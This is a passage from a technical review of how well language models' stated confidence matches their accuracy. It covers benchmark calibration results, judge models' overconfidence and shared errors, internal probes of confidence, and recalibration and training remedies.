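Some reasoning models remain badly calibrated. Qwen3-Next's reasoning version had an ECE of 0.822 on Humanity's Last Exam, with an average confidence of 93%. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning answered 91.5% of its usable MMLU-Pro responses correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.578.

### Results for newer models

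As of early December 2026, no calibration figures appear to be public for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), a study of question answering by AI agents that covers models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the condition with buried evidence, the models gave 167 wrong answers. They stated a confidence above 80 for 120 of these (72%) and below 50 for only 15.

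The models routinely stated confidence of 90 to 100 but were right far less often than that. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the 72% figure, which does not prove it alone because even a perfectly calibrated model gets some high-confidence answers wrong.

Models' confidence is much less accurate on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), a leading model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The paper attributes the errors to the model's tendency to mistake a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof.

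The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the nine conjectures it rated at 80% or more, and two of the 42 it rated below 60%. A mathematician with limited time could sensibly start with the highest-rated conjectures and ignore the percentages themselves.

### Where "overconfident" holds

Studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things. Within a single paper, GPT-4's ECE differed by a factor of 15 between questions about trivia and questions about misconceptions. Results vary with subject as well as difficulty. Across the 80 models, the wording score's AUROC was over 10% higher for math, physics, biology and health than for law, history, philosophy and psychology. The prompt can also change the result. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each, instead of one guess, its ECE on TruthfulQA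 fell from 0.350 to 0.198. The choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion, as the results on the 87 conjectures are a failure by Brier score but a modest success by AUROC.

Small models and most models from 2023 are overconfident on nearly any test. Every model with published results on Humanity's Last Exam was overconfident on it, as was the one model tested on open conjectures. On material they have mastered, strong models state confidence within a few points of their accuracy, and GPT-5 Nano on school math and Claude Opus 4.6 on ConfidenceBench were not overconfident. Most commercial uses fall between school math and open conjectures, so published figures aren't enough to determine how far to trust a particular model's confidence scores on a particular job.

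### Whether models act on their confidence

If a model's confidence score reflects what the model believes, the score should affect what the model does. Wang and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by letting models decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and an incorrect answer lost up to 100 points, depending on the penalty stated in the prompt.

With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c). Answering is worthwhile only when this is at least zero, which means:

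c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a model is 80% confident that the Danube is Europe's longest river and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. Its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, so it should abstain. It should answer only if it is at least 90% confident.

The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence barely changed either, which is correct because a penalty does not affect whether an answer is true. But the models failed to use that confidence to decide when to abstain. The researchers then made this decision for each model by applying the threshold to its stated confidence. For penalties (λ) of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5 Nano's score from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. These scores are points divided by 1 + λ, which makes them comparable across penalties.

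All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Their confidence on these hard questions was too inflated to be worth following at high stakes. On GSM8K, the threshold slightly lowered GPT-5 Nano's score because the model is underconfident there and withheld some correct answers.

The experiment's prompt told models to "provide your best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining. A second version told them to abstain if they were not confident enough, and their behavior hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may have an internal estimate that fits its decisions better than the number it writes. Either way, a developer who wants a system to abstain when it is unsure should check the scores on similar questions and then apply the threshold in software, rather than rely on the model to apply it.

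### What developers report

Developers rarely publish calibration figures, which measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Around May 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included a calibration figure, though each had results on dozens of benchmarks. GPT-4's technical report had included one years earlier. The researchers present their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The review predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it cannot show whether their reports also omit calibration.

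Leaderboards have a similar bias. The one for Humanity's Last Exam lists calibration error but ranks models by accuracy, even though Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, stresses that calibration matters. Most benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, so a developer could add a calibration figure by asking the model to include its confidence in each response.

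## How well judge models know when their verdicts are wrong

In three recent studies that used ordinary prompts, the calibration error of judge models' stated confidence ranged from about 8 to 74 percentage points. Most of that range comes from differences in accuracy, because judges tend to state about 90% confidence whether they are usually right or usually wrong.

### Hard pairs with a known answer

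Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test judges against objective answers instead of human preferences. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding several times, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 items pairs a right response with a wrong one, and the judge has to pick the right one. Because the same model wrote both, differences in style are little help in telling them apart.

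The pairs are especially hard to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of a second set made from its own responses. It answered 64.6% of the original questions correctly, almost the same as its accuracy in judging GPT-4o's pairs. In coding, however, it solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly.

Accuracy on JudgeBench can fall well below 50% because of how the benchmark handles ties and inconsistent verdicts. The judge sees each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. If it picks a different response each time, or declares a tie both times, the item counts as wrong. A judge that always chose the first response would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score 25%. PandaLM, an older model trained to judge, declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts and scored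 13%.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used these pairs to test the confidence of 14 models. Their prompt asks for a JSON object with the selected response, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation, in that order, so the explanation cannot inform the score. These are eight of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence (points) | Accuracy plus ECE |
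|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 88.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 89.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 94.5% |

The last column gives a judge's average confidence if the judge is overconfident at every level, because its ECE is then its average confidence minus its accuracy. Otherwise, the column gives an upper limit on that average. The value is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 judges, so the worst judges were about as confident as the best.

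The scoring rule may account for some of the overconfidence. The prompt doesn't allow ties, so Mistral Nemo's 20% suggests that Tian and colleagues either used the swapped-order rule or counted unusable output as wrong. Under the swapped-order rule, a judge must be right in both orders to get an item correct, but each confidence score refers to only one verdict. Suppose a judge states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time in each order, with independent errors. It would be right in both orders on only 64% of pairs, so its ECE would be 16 points even though its individual verdicts are calibrated. The gap would be smaller if the judge tended to err on the same pairs in both orders, and larger if it favored one position.

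Tian and colleagues also propose a measure called the TH-Score. It uses only the verdicts whose confidence is within a margin of either end of the scale, normally 10 points:

TH-Score = (e^(a − 0.5) − 1) × s

Here a is the accuracy of those verdicts and s is their percentage of all verdicts. For GPT-4.1, 38.0% of verdicts fell in this range and 83.5% of those were right, which gives (e^0.335 − 1) × 38.0 = 15.1. The published score is 7.55, and the other published scores are also about half of what the formula gives. This does not affect the ranking.

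A judge gets a higher TH-Score when it gives many extreme confidence scores and the verdicts that go with them are right. This doesn't measure calibration, because a score of 91 counts the same as a score of 99, and a right verdict with a confidence of 5 raises the total. The result also depends on the margin that defines an extreme score. With a margin of 5 points, only 1% of GPT-4.1's verdicts qualify. One of the two strongest judges had 131 verdicts within that margin, and all of them were right (the paper's tables disagree about whether this was DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B). A strong judge's highest scores can therefore be very informative, even on hard material.

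### Grading students' answers

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open models decide whether a student's answer met a rubric item. They used about 22,800 responses from one set of long chemistry answers and two sets of short science answers, and compared three kinds of confidence: a stated score from 1 to 10, rescaled to 0–1; agreement among five samples; and the probability of the "yes" or "no" token.

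Stated confidence had the lowest average expected calibration error, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token confidence. Agreement was poorly calibrated because the five samples rarely disagreed. They all gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time, so agreement confidence averaged about 0.97, but the majority verdict was right only about 74% of the time. Scores from the other two methods were also mostly high, with 86% above 0.8.

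None of the methods was good at identifying wrong verdicts. The average AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on the dataset and model size. For the larger models, token confidence did slightly better than stated confidence on two of the three datasets, although its ECE was worse.

The best grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average ECE of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.668. Its confidence scores were barely more useful than a constant equal to its overall accuracy. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.182 on the chemistry answers, against 0.187 for the constant, but 0.196 against 0.191 on one of the short-answer sets. The other three large models did worse than the constant on every dataset. Changing GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort made almost no difference. A school that allowed errors in only 5% of automatically accepted grades could accept at most a fifth of the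 verdicts this way.

### Why the two studies agree

The judges were about equally confident in both studies, although the expected calibration error (ECE) was 74 points on JudgeBench and averaged 17 points on students' answers. The error was smaller in the grading study mainly because the judges were right more often. Their average accuracy there was between 70% and 78% in every condition, and adding the ECE of their stated confidence gives a rough estimate of their average confidence, between 89% and 96%.

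A third study, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), supports this explanation. It tested some of the same models on a different task, judging whether a text was supported by its source. GPT-4o was right about 81% of the time, and its ECE was 8.0 points, compared with 39.3 on JudgeBench. ECE was also lower than on JudgeBench for GPT-4.1 (11.2 points, compared with 26.4) and Claude Sonnet 4 (8.4, compared with 18.0). The comparison is rough because Hsiao used a different kind of bin and JudgeBench is unusually hard for GPT-4o.

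Newer judges did no better on Hsiao's task. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 10.2 points, GPT-5.4 12.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13.1, and their accuracy was close to GPT-4o's. ECE was lower when the prompt included a warning about overconfidence and an instruction to argue both sides.

In both the JudgeBench and grading studies, asking the judge for a number also often worked better than more elaborate methods. On JudgeBench, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten samples for nine of the 14 judges, and a lower ECE than token confidence for six of the eight judges that had both stated and token confidence. Agreement had a lower ECE than stated confidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash (14.4 points against 30.5), DeepSeek-R1 (7.2 against 12.1), two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Mistral Nemo. All of these except Mistral Nemo can reason at length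 before a verdict, which may make an uncertain verdict more likely to change between samples. But o3-mini also reasons, and its ECE was slightly higher with agreement than with stated confidence.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that when the verdict is a field in a JSON record, token confidence rises above 0.999, leaving little room to tell verdicts apart. On three Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher token confidence than right ones, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49. VERDI instead computes confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example from whether the individual checks match the final verdict. Its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.70 on the Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.80 on GPT-5.4-mini. Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never returned them, and Gemini models stopped with version 3.0 Pro.

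### Ratings used as measurements

Social scientists use language models to rate texts for qualities such as politeness or hate speech, then analyze the ratings statistically. A rating of 62 out of 100 is not simply right or wrong, so Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, count it as correct if it falls within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points. The model states the probability that it does. (A model could also state a range that adapts to each text.)

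Across 14 such qualities, the average ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5-nano to 0.54 for Ministral-8B. GPT-5-mini's ratings matched the human ranking of the texts best, but its ECE was 0.47. On the four open models, token confidence was much better calibrated than stated confidence, with ECEs of 0.18 to 0.23 compared with 0.43 to 0.54. A likely reason is that a model splits its probability among nearby ratings such as 60, 61, 62 and 65, which keeps token confidence low on a task where the models are often wrong.

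The researchers also show that filtering out low-confidence ratings can move a result further from the one obtained with human labels. They estimated how strongly changes in inflation were related to the "hawkishness" of US Federal Reserve minutes, meaning how far the text leans toward tighter monetary policy. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with GPT-5-nano's ratings. Keeping only the ratings with a confidence above 90 reduced it to 0.0261.

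Wang and colleagues blame miscalibration, but the filter could have changed the slope even if the confidence scores had been calibrated, because the sentences that a model finds easy to rate may not be typical of the minutes. Estimating the slope from human labels on the same filtered sentences would separate the two explanations, but the human figure comes from the unfiltered set. Although the example is a single regression on 37 documents, it is a good reason to check whether discarding low-confidence records changes the kind of material that remains.

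### A score for each field

A single confidence score does not show which part of a long record is wrong. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) had GPT-5 extract up to 56 types of personal information from documents. It filled in 97.9% of the fields correctly, but only 46% of the records had no errors. A confidence of 0.98 could therefore be about right for a typical field and far too high for the whole record.

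The CONSTRUCT method has a second model check the record in five separate calls. Some calls rate the whole record, some rate each field, and others list the fields that look wrong. A listed field gets a score of 0.1 and the others get 0.9. The software then averages each field's scores.

It also combines the field scores into a score for the whole record using their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. If four fields score 0.99, 0.98, 0.16 and 0.03, their ordinary mean is 0.54 but their harmonic mean is about 0.10. The lower figure makes more sense because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong.

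CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC than the alternatives on all four of the researchers' datasets. Among the alternatives, asking about each field in a separate call worked better than asking about all of them at once. If the same holds for grading, a judge that gives 20 rubric verdicts and 20 confidence scores in one call may produce less reliable confidence scores than one that handles each item separately.

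Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which sells such a tool, and they also prepared the test data. They say their scores are meant to detect errors, not to be calibrated, so a field with a score of 0.16 does not necessarily have a 16% chance of being right.

### When the human labels disagree

A judge cannot always match human labels if people would not give the same labels again. In SummEval, a set of expert ratings of summaries, how much the raters agree depends heavily on the question. Hsiao measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha is 0.80 for whether a summary is faithful to its source, 0.55 for whether it reads well as a paragraph, and 0.40 for whether it covers the important content.

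Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared each human rater's score with the rounded average of the other raters' scores. The two matched 51% of the time on a set of essays by language learners, and between 55% and 73% of the time on five other sets. A judge model that gives 90% confidence on such items is predicting that it will match the label much more often than another person would.

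Some of the mismatch comes from how researchers turn several ratings into one label. On the essays, 47% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. A judge that chose the lower level was just as close to the average, but its verdict counted as wrong.

Judges can match the label more often than people agree with each other, because an average of several ratings is steadier than any one of them. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, an individual rater matched the others 55% of the time, while the judges matched the label 65% to 72% of the time. This doesn't mean the judges read the answers better than people did, since a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the label 68% of the time.

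A team can reduce this problem by measuring calibration separately on items where the raters were unanimous. If a judge is overconfident on those items too, disagreement among the raters does not explain it.

### Mistakes that models share

A judge may also make the same mistake as the model it is judging. If both have wrongly learned that the Danube is Europe's longest river, the judge will mark that answer correct in every run, so repeated sampling won't reveal the error.

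Using a different model as the judge helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33% too. But more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when different companies had made them.

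The researchers then used some models' answers as the answer key for the rest. Each of these judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

A judge may also be more confident when it rates responses from a related model. Xie and colleagues had six models rate the responses of Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 70B gave them an average of 7.9 out of 9 with a token confidence of 0.95, while the averages for all six judges were 6.5 and 0.65. Xie and colleagues suspect that models favor responses that resemble their own. However, the responses in these comparisons all came from Llama 2 models, so Llama 2 70B may simply be confident regardless of which model wrote the response.

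Rao and Callison-Burch examined the rubric verdicts on which Jev, the commercial model that returns only a choice and a confidence score, was most confident but disagreed with the human label. Three language models from different companies judged the same items and gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. A second judge's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a confident verdict is right.

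Some of these "errors" may be faults in the labels. On all seven sets with rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of them, every judge's average rating was lower than the human average. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

Combining judges can still help when their mistakes differ. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending Jev's least confident verdicts to one of the three language models. Accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The gain was larger on JudgeBench, where Tian and colleagues had one model read several judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations before deciding. When Qwen3-235B made the final decision, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 11.8 to 6.4 points. A majority vote reached 80.0% accuracy.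 When GPT-4o made the final decision, accuracy was only 49.7%, so the method depends on a model that can distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

Because models share so many mistakes, a team that sends only disputed or low-confidence verdicts to people will miss the errors that every judge makes confidently. People should also check a sample of the verdicts on which all the judges agreed.

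## Why stated confidence goes wrong and how it can be corrected

Ordinary training does little to reward a language model for stating an accurate confidence score. Researchers have proposed several causes of overconfidence, but no single cause fits all the evidence. The remedies with the best results all use a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

### Proposed causes

Preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer, may make models overconfident. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns to sound sure whether or not it is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this as a cause. The usual evidence is a pair of OpenAI charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so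 afterwards. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model's responses and makes highly rewarded kinds of response more likely.) But the charts show token confidence on multiple-choice questions. Tian and colleagues found that in models tuned this way, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, so the charts are weak evidence about the number a model writes.

Evidence is mixed on how training affects stated confidence. In *From Sampling to Cognition* (2026), Li, He and colleagues applied standard reinforcement learning to two models that had no preference tuning. Expected calibration error rose from 26.5 to 30.9 points for Llama 3 8B but fell from 27.3 to 18.2 for Mistral 7B. Both models were poorly calibrated before this training, so preference tuning can't be the only cause of poor calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and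 Ungar, 2026) gives figures for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and for versions tuned to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence was at most 52% in the base version and 88% in the tuned one. Mistral 7B's average confidence hardly differed between the two versions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames hallucination on tests that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews give no credit for abstaining. It proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above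 t. Wang and colleagues put similar penalties in the prompt in their abstention experiment, but these had little effect on the models, so the penalty probably has to be part of training too.

This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't directly explain why a model gives a doubtful answer a confidence score of 95, since that score doesn't affect the result of a right-or-wrong test.

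Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed (53.3% before training and 53.9% after), but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. These figures are consistent with a model that stated about 93% confidence on average before training and nearly 100% every time after it. Training with this reward made the overconfidence worse, but most of it was already there.

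That suggests a cause in the text from which models first learn. Li, He and colleagues say that this text rarely expresses uncertainty, so a model that imitates it sounds sure of itself. They don't test the idea, and base models are not always so confident. When Miao and Ungar asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to rate its chances of answering a question correctly, without answering it, its average confidence was only 59% to 67%. Some of the questions differed from those Damani and colleagues used, but the way of asking probably matters too, because in Damani and colleagues' prompt the model had already committed to an answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that choosing an answer can inflate a model's confidence in it, as happens with people.

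A model may also be suggestible, so that when it has little information about a claim, it rates the claim as likely simply because the claim is in the prompt. In Kim and Kang's tests, correct answers that the researchers supplied got only 0.056 more confidence than wrong ones, which fits this explanation. Another sign is too much total confidence in contradictory answers. Only one river can be the longest in Europe, so a model's confidence scores for the Volga, the Danube and the Dnieper should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. On new kinds of questions the sums exceeded 1, even for a model they had trained to be calibrated. The model had produced those answers itself, so this is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar claims.

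### What happens inside the model

A model might be overconfident because it has no information about whether its answer is right, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when writing the score. Studies of hidden states mostly support the second explanation. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a probe on the hidden state at the end of Gemma 3 4B's answers told right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

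Kumaran and colleagues investigated when a model computes its confidence score. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer, then had it rate its confidence, without any reasoning, by picking one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They focused on the model's hidden state at the line break right after the answer. A hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, and the request for a rating comes later, so any information about confidence at the line break must have formed before the request.

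Several experiments suggest that the rating comes from there:

- The researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying from another high-confidence question did not have this effect.
- They replaced the answer's content with an average over other answers, which sent confidence to the lowest phrase. Restoring only the hidden state at the line break brought part of it back.
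- With a shorter prompt, they prevented the last token before the rating from drawing on the question and answer directly. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When they cut it off from the line break instead, about 21% changed.

With the full prompt, cutting off the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information also travels through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues see the stored evaluation as the main route to the score. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral Small, the information was also spread across the reasoning text.

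The stored evaluation contains more than token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. The additional information does not necessarily make the evaluation better, since the average token probability discriminated slightly better than stated confidence (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

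Miao and Ungar studied why stated confidence differs from accuracy in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe on the hidden state before the model began to answer, to predict how often it would get a question right over 50 attempts. They trained another to predict stated confidence. Both probes worked reasonably well on Qwen2.5-7B, but they relied on different directions in the hidden state. The cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the hidden state contains a good estimate of the model's accuracy, but the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

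Two probes at a right angle to each other can still give related readings. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together. A probe that uses only the first is at a right angle to one that uses only the second, yet their readings always agree. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random ones, but angles alone cannot show how closely the readings match.

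Miao and Ungar's other main finding is that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy can become opposed when the prompt asks for a solution as well as a rating. The two directions were weakly aligned when the prompt asked only for a rating, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, but the similarity fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model misclassifies effort as engagement, which raises its confidence on the hardest problems.

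The name is too strong, because the model had not yet written any reasoning when the effect was measured. The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the analysis used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The instruction to solve the problem is therefore enough to produce the effect. Cacioli's *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) looked at a model that did reason first. Longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence (a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after allowing for difficulty). The paper describes this as consistent with contamination, but the effort explanation predicts the opposite. A simpler explanation is that hard questions take longer and deserve less confidence.

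The accounts of Kumaran and colleagues and of Miao and Ungar can both be true. A model could store an evaluation of its answer and report it later, even if that evaluation uses only part of what the model has encoded about its own accuracy. The accounts differ on how good the evaluation is, and the tasks may explain why. Gemma rated an answer already in its context, whereas Miao and Ungar's models predicted their success on a question before attempting it. A record that puts the confidence score after the verdict is closer to Gemma's task. Running both analyses on the same model and prompt would show whether both accounts hold there.

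Miao and Ungar also used their probes to correct the stated score. Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the hidden state, a technique called steering, raises or lowers the number the model writes. For each math problem, they steered the stated score toward the accuracy their probe predicted. When they averaged 50 stated scores per problem, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Steering requires access to the model's hidden states, and a team with that access could store the probe's prediction directly instead of steering the model to write it.

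### Recalibration on labeled data

Recalibration corrects a model's scores in software without changing the model. It requires a sample of records whose verdicts someone has checked, such as the 200 used earlier to explain ECE. In that sample, the judge was right on 80 of the 100 verdicts it gave with confidence 0.9 and on 50 of the 100 it gave with confidence 0.6.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the sample, where s is the original score:

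corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

Software chooses the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. With only two different scores, the curve can match both observed rates exactly. A rate of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. A rate of 0.50 means even odds, with a logarithm of 0. This gives two equations:

0.9a + b = 1.386

0.6a + b = 0

The solution is a = 4.62 and b = −2.77. For a new verdict, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.80, and 0.6 becomes 0.50. The curve also corrects scores that were not in the sample, so 0.75 becomes 0.67 and 1.0 becomes 0.86. Some versions use the log-odds of the score in place of s. They can't correct a score of exactly 1, because its log-odds are infinite, which is a problem with models that often report 100% confidence.

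Isotonic regression merges scores into groups by the same procedure as the reliability diagrams of Dimitriadis and colleagues, then gives each score the accuracy of its group. In this sample it also turns 0.9 into 0.80 and 0.6 into 0.50. It can fit any rising curve but needs more data than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers.

Either method brings ECE on these 200 records from 0.10 to 0. The team should then test the correction on other records, because it always looks good on the records used to fit it.

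AUROC stays at 0.665 because it depends only on how correct records rank against incorrect ones, and a correction that always rises with the score leaves that ranking unchanged. The 20 wrong verdicts at 0.9, for example, still share a score with the 80 right ones, now 0.80. Where isotonic regression merges groups, it turns some comparisons into ties, which can move AUROC slightly in either direction but never puts a wrongly ordered pair in the right order.

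Better ranking requires more information. The earlier judge always states 0.8 and is right on 95 of 100 legal answers and 65 of 100 medical ones. Correcting its confidence separately for each subject gives 0.95 and 0.65, and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.73 entirely because the correction uses the subject.

A correction also depends on the data it was fitted on. GPT-5 Nano was underconfident on school math and badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam. A correction fitted on the math questions would raise its confidence scores and worsen its overconfidence on the exam. A team should therefore refit the correction whenever the model, the prompt or the type of item changes.

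### Prompting and self-generated distractors

Prompting needs no labels and no access to the model's internals, but the gains are less reliable. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted three small models three times each for their top answers and averaged the confidence scores. Average ECE over five sets of questions fell by no more than 0.023 for any model. Miao and Ungar tested SteerConf, which combines scores from cautious and confident versions of a prompt. On math problems, it reduced ECE for Mistral and Qwen but raised it from 14.9 to 46.3 points for Llama.

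Having the model write several distractors, or plausible alternatives to its answer, is meant to reduce suggestibility. Cacioli mentions a method of this kind by Wang and Stengel-Eskin. In a simple version, the model states its confidence in each distractor separately, and software divides the model's confidence in its original answer by the total.

Suppose a model gives the answer "Danube" a confidence of 0.9, then gives "Volga" 0.8 and "Dnieper" 0.3 when asked about them separately. The total is 2.0, so the corrected score for "Danube" is 0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45. On another question, the model gives its answer 0.9 and two distractors 0.05 each. These add up to 1.0, so the score stays at 0.90. A monotonic correction could not separate the two answers this way, because it would map their equal starting scores to the same value.

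The method needs an extra call for every distractor, and the alternatives must exclude one another. Otherwise, two names for the same answer, such as "the Volga" and "the Volga River", would wrongly count as competing answers. For a judge with two possible verdicts, the only distractor is the opposite verdict. If the judge gives "incorrect" a confidence of 0.9 and "correct" 0.6, the corrected score for "incorrect" is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

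### Training with a scoring rule

ConfTuner trains a model to write better scores by adapting the Brier score to tokens. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence. The training software then reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible score i from 0 to 100, and computes this loss, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

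If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.9 and "50" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.034 when the answer is right and 0.754 when it is wrong. Training reduces the average loss, which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score closest to its actual chance of being right. Training needs only a mark of right or wrong for each answer, not a target score.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. The new-task averages below cover school math, trivia, common misconceptions and questions with implicit reasoning steps.

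| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, four new tasks | AUROC, four new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

The higher AUROC suggests that training draws on information the model already had but left out of its scores. The benefits vary, though. Qwen remained badly calibrated, and its ECE on school math did not change.

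The researchers also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, which is close to a judge's job. Averaged over all five tasks, its ratings had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A team could use a small model this way to score the answers of a closed model it cannot train.

Damani and colleagues instead build calibration into the reward for reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and state a confidence q. The reward is:

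reward = y − (q − y)²

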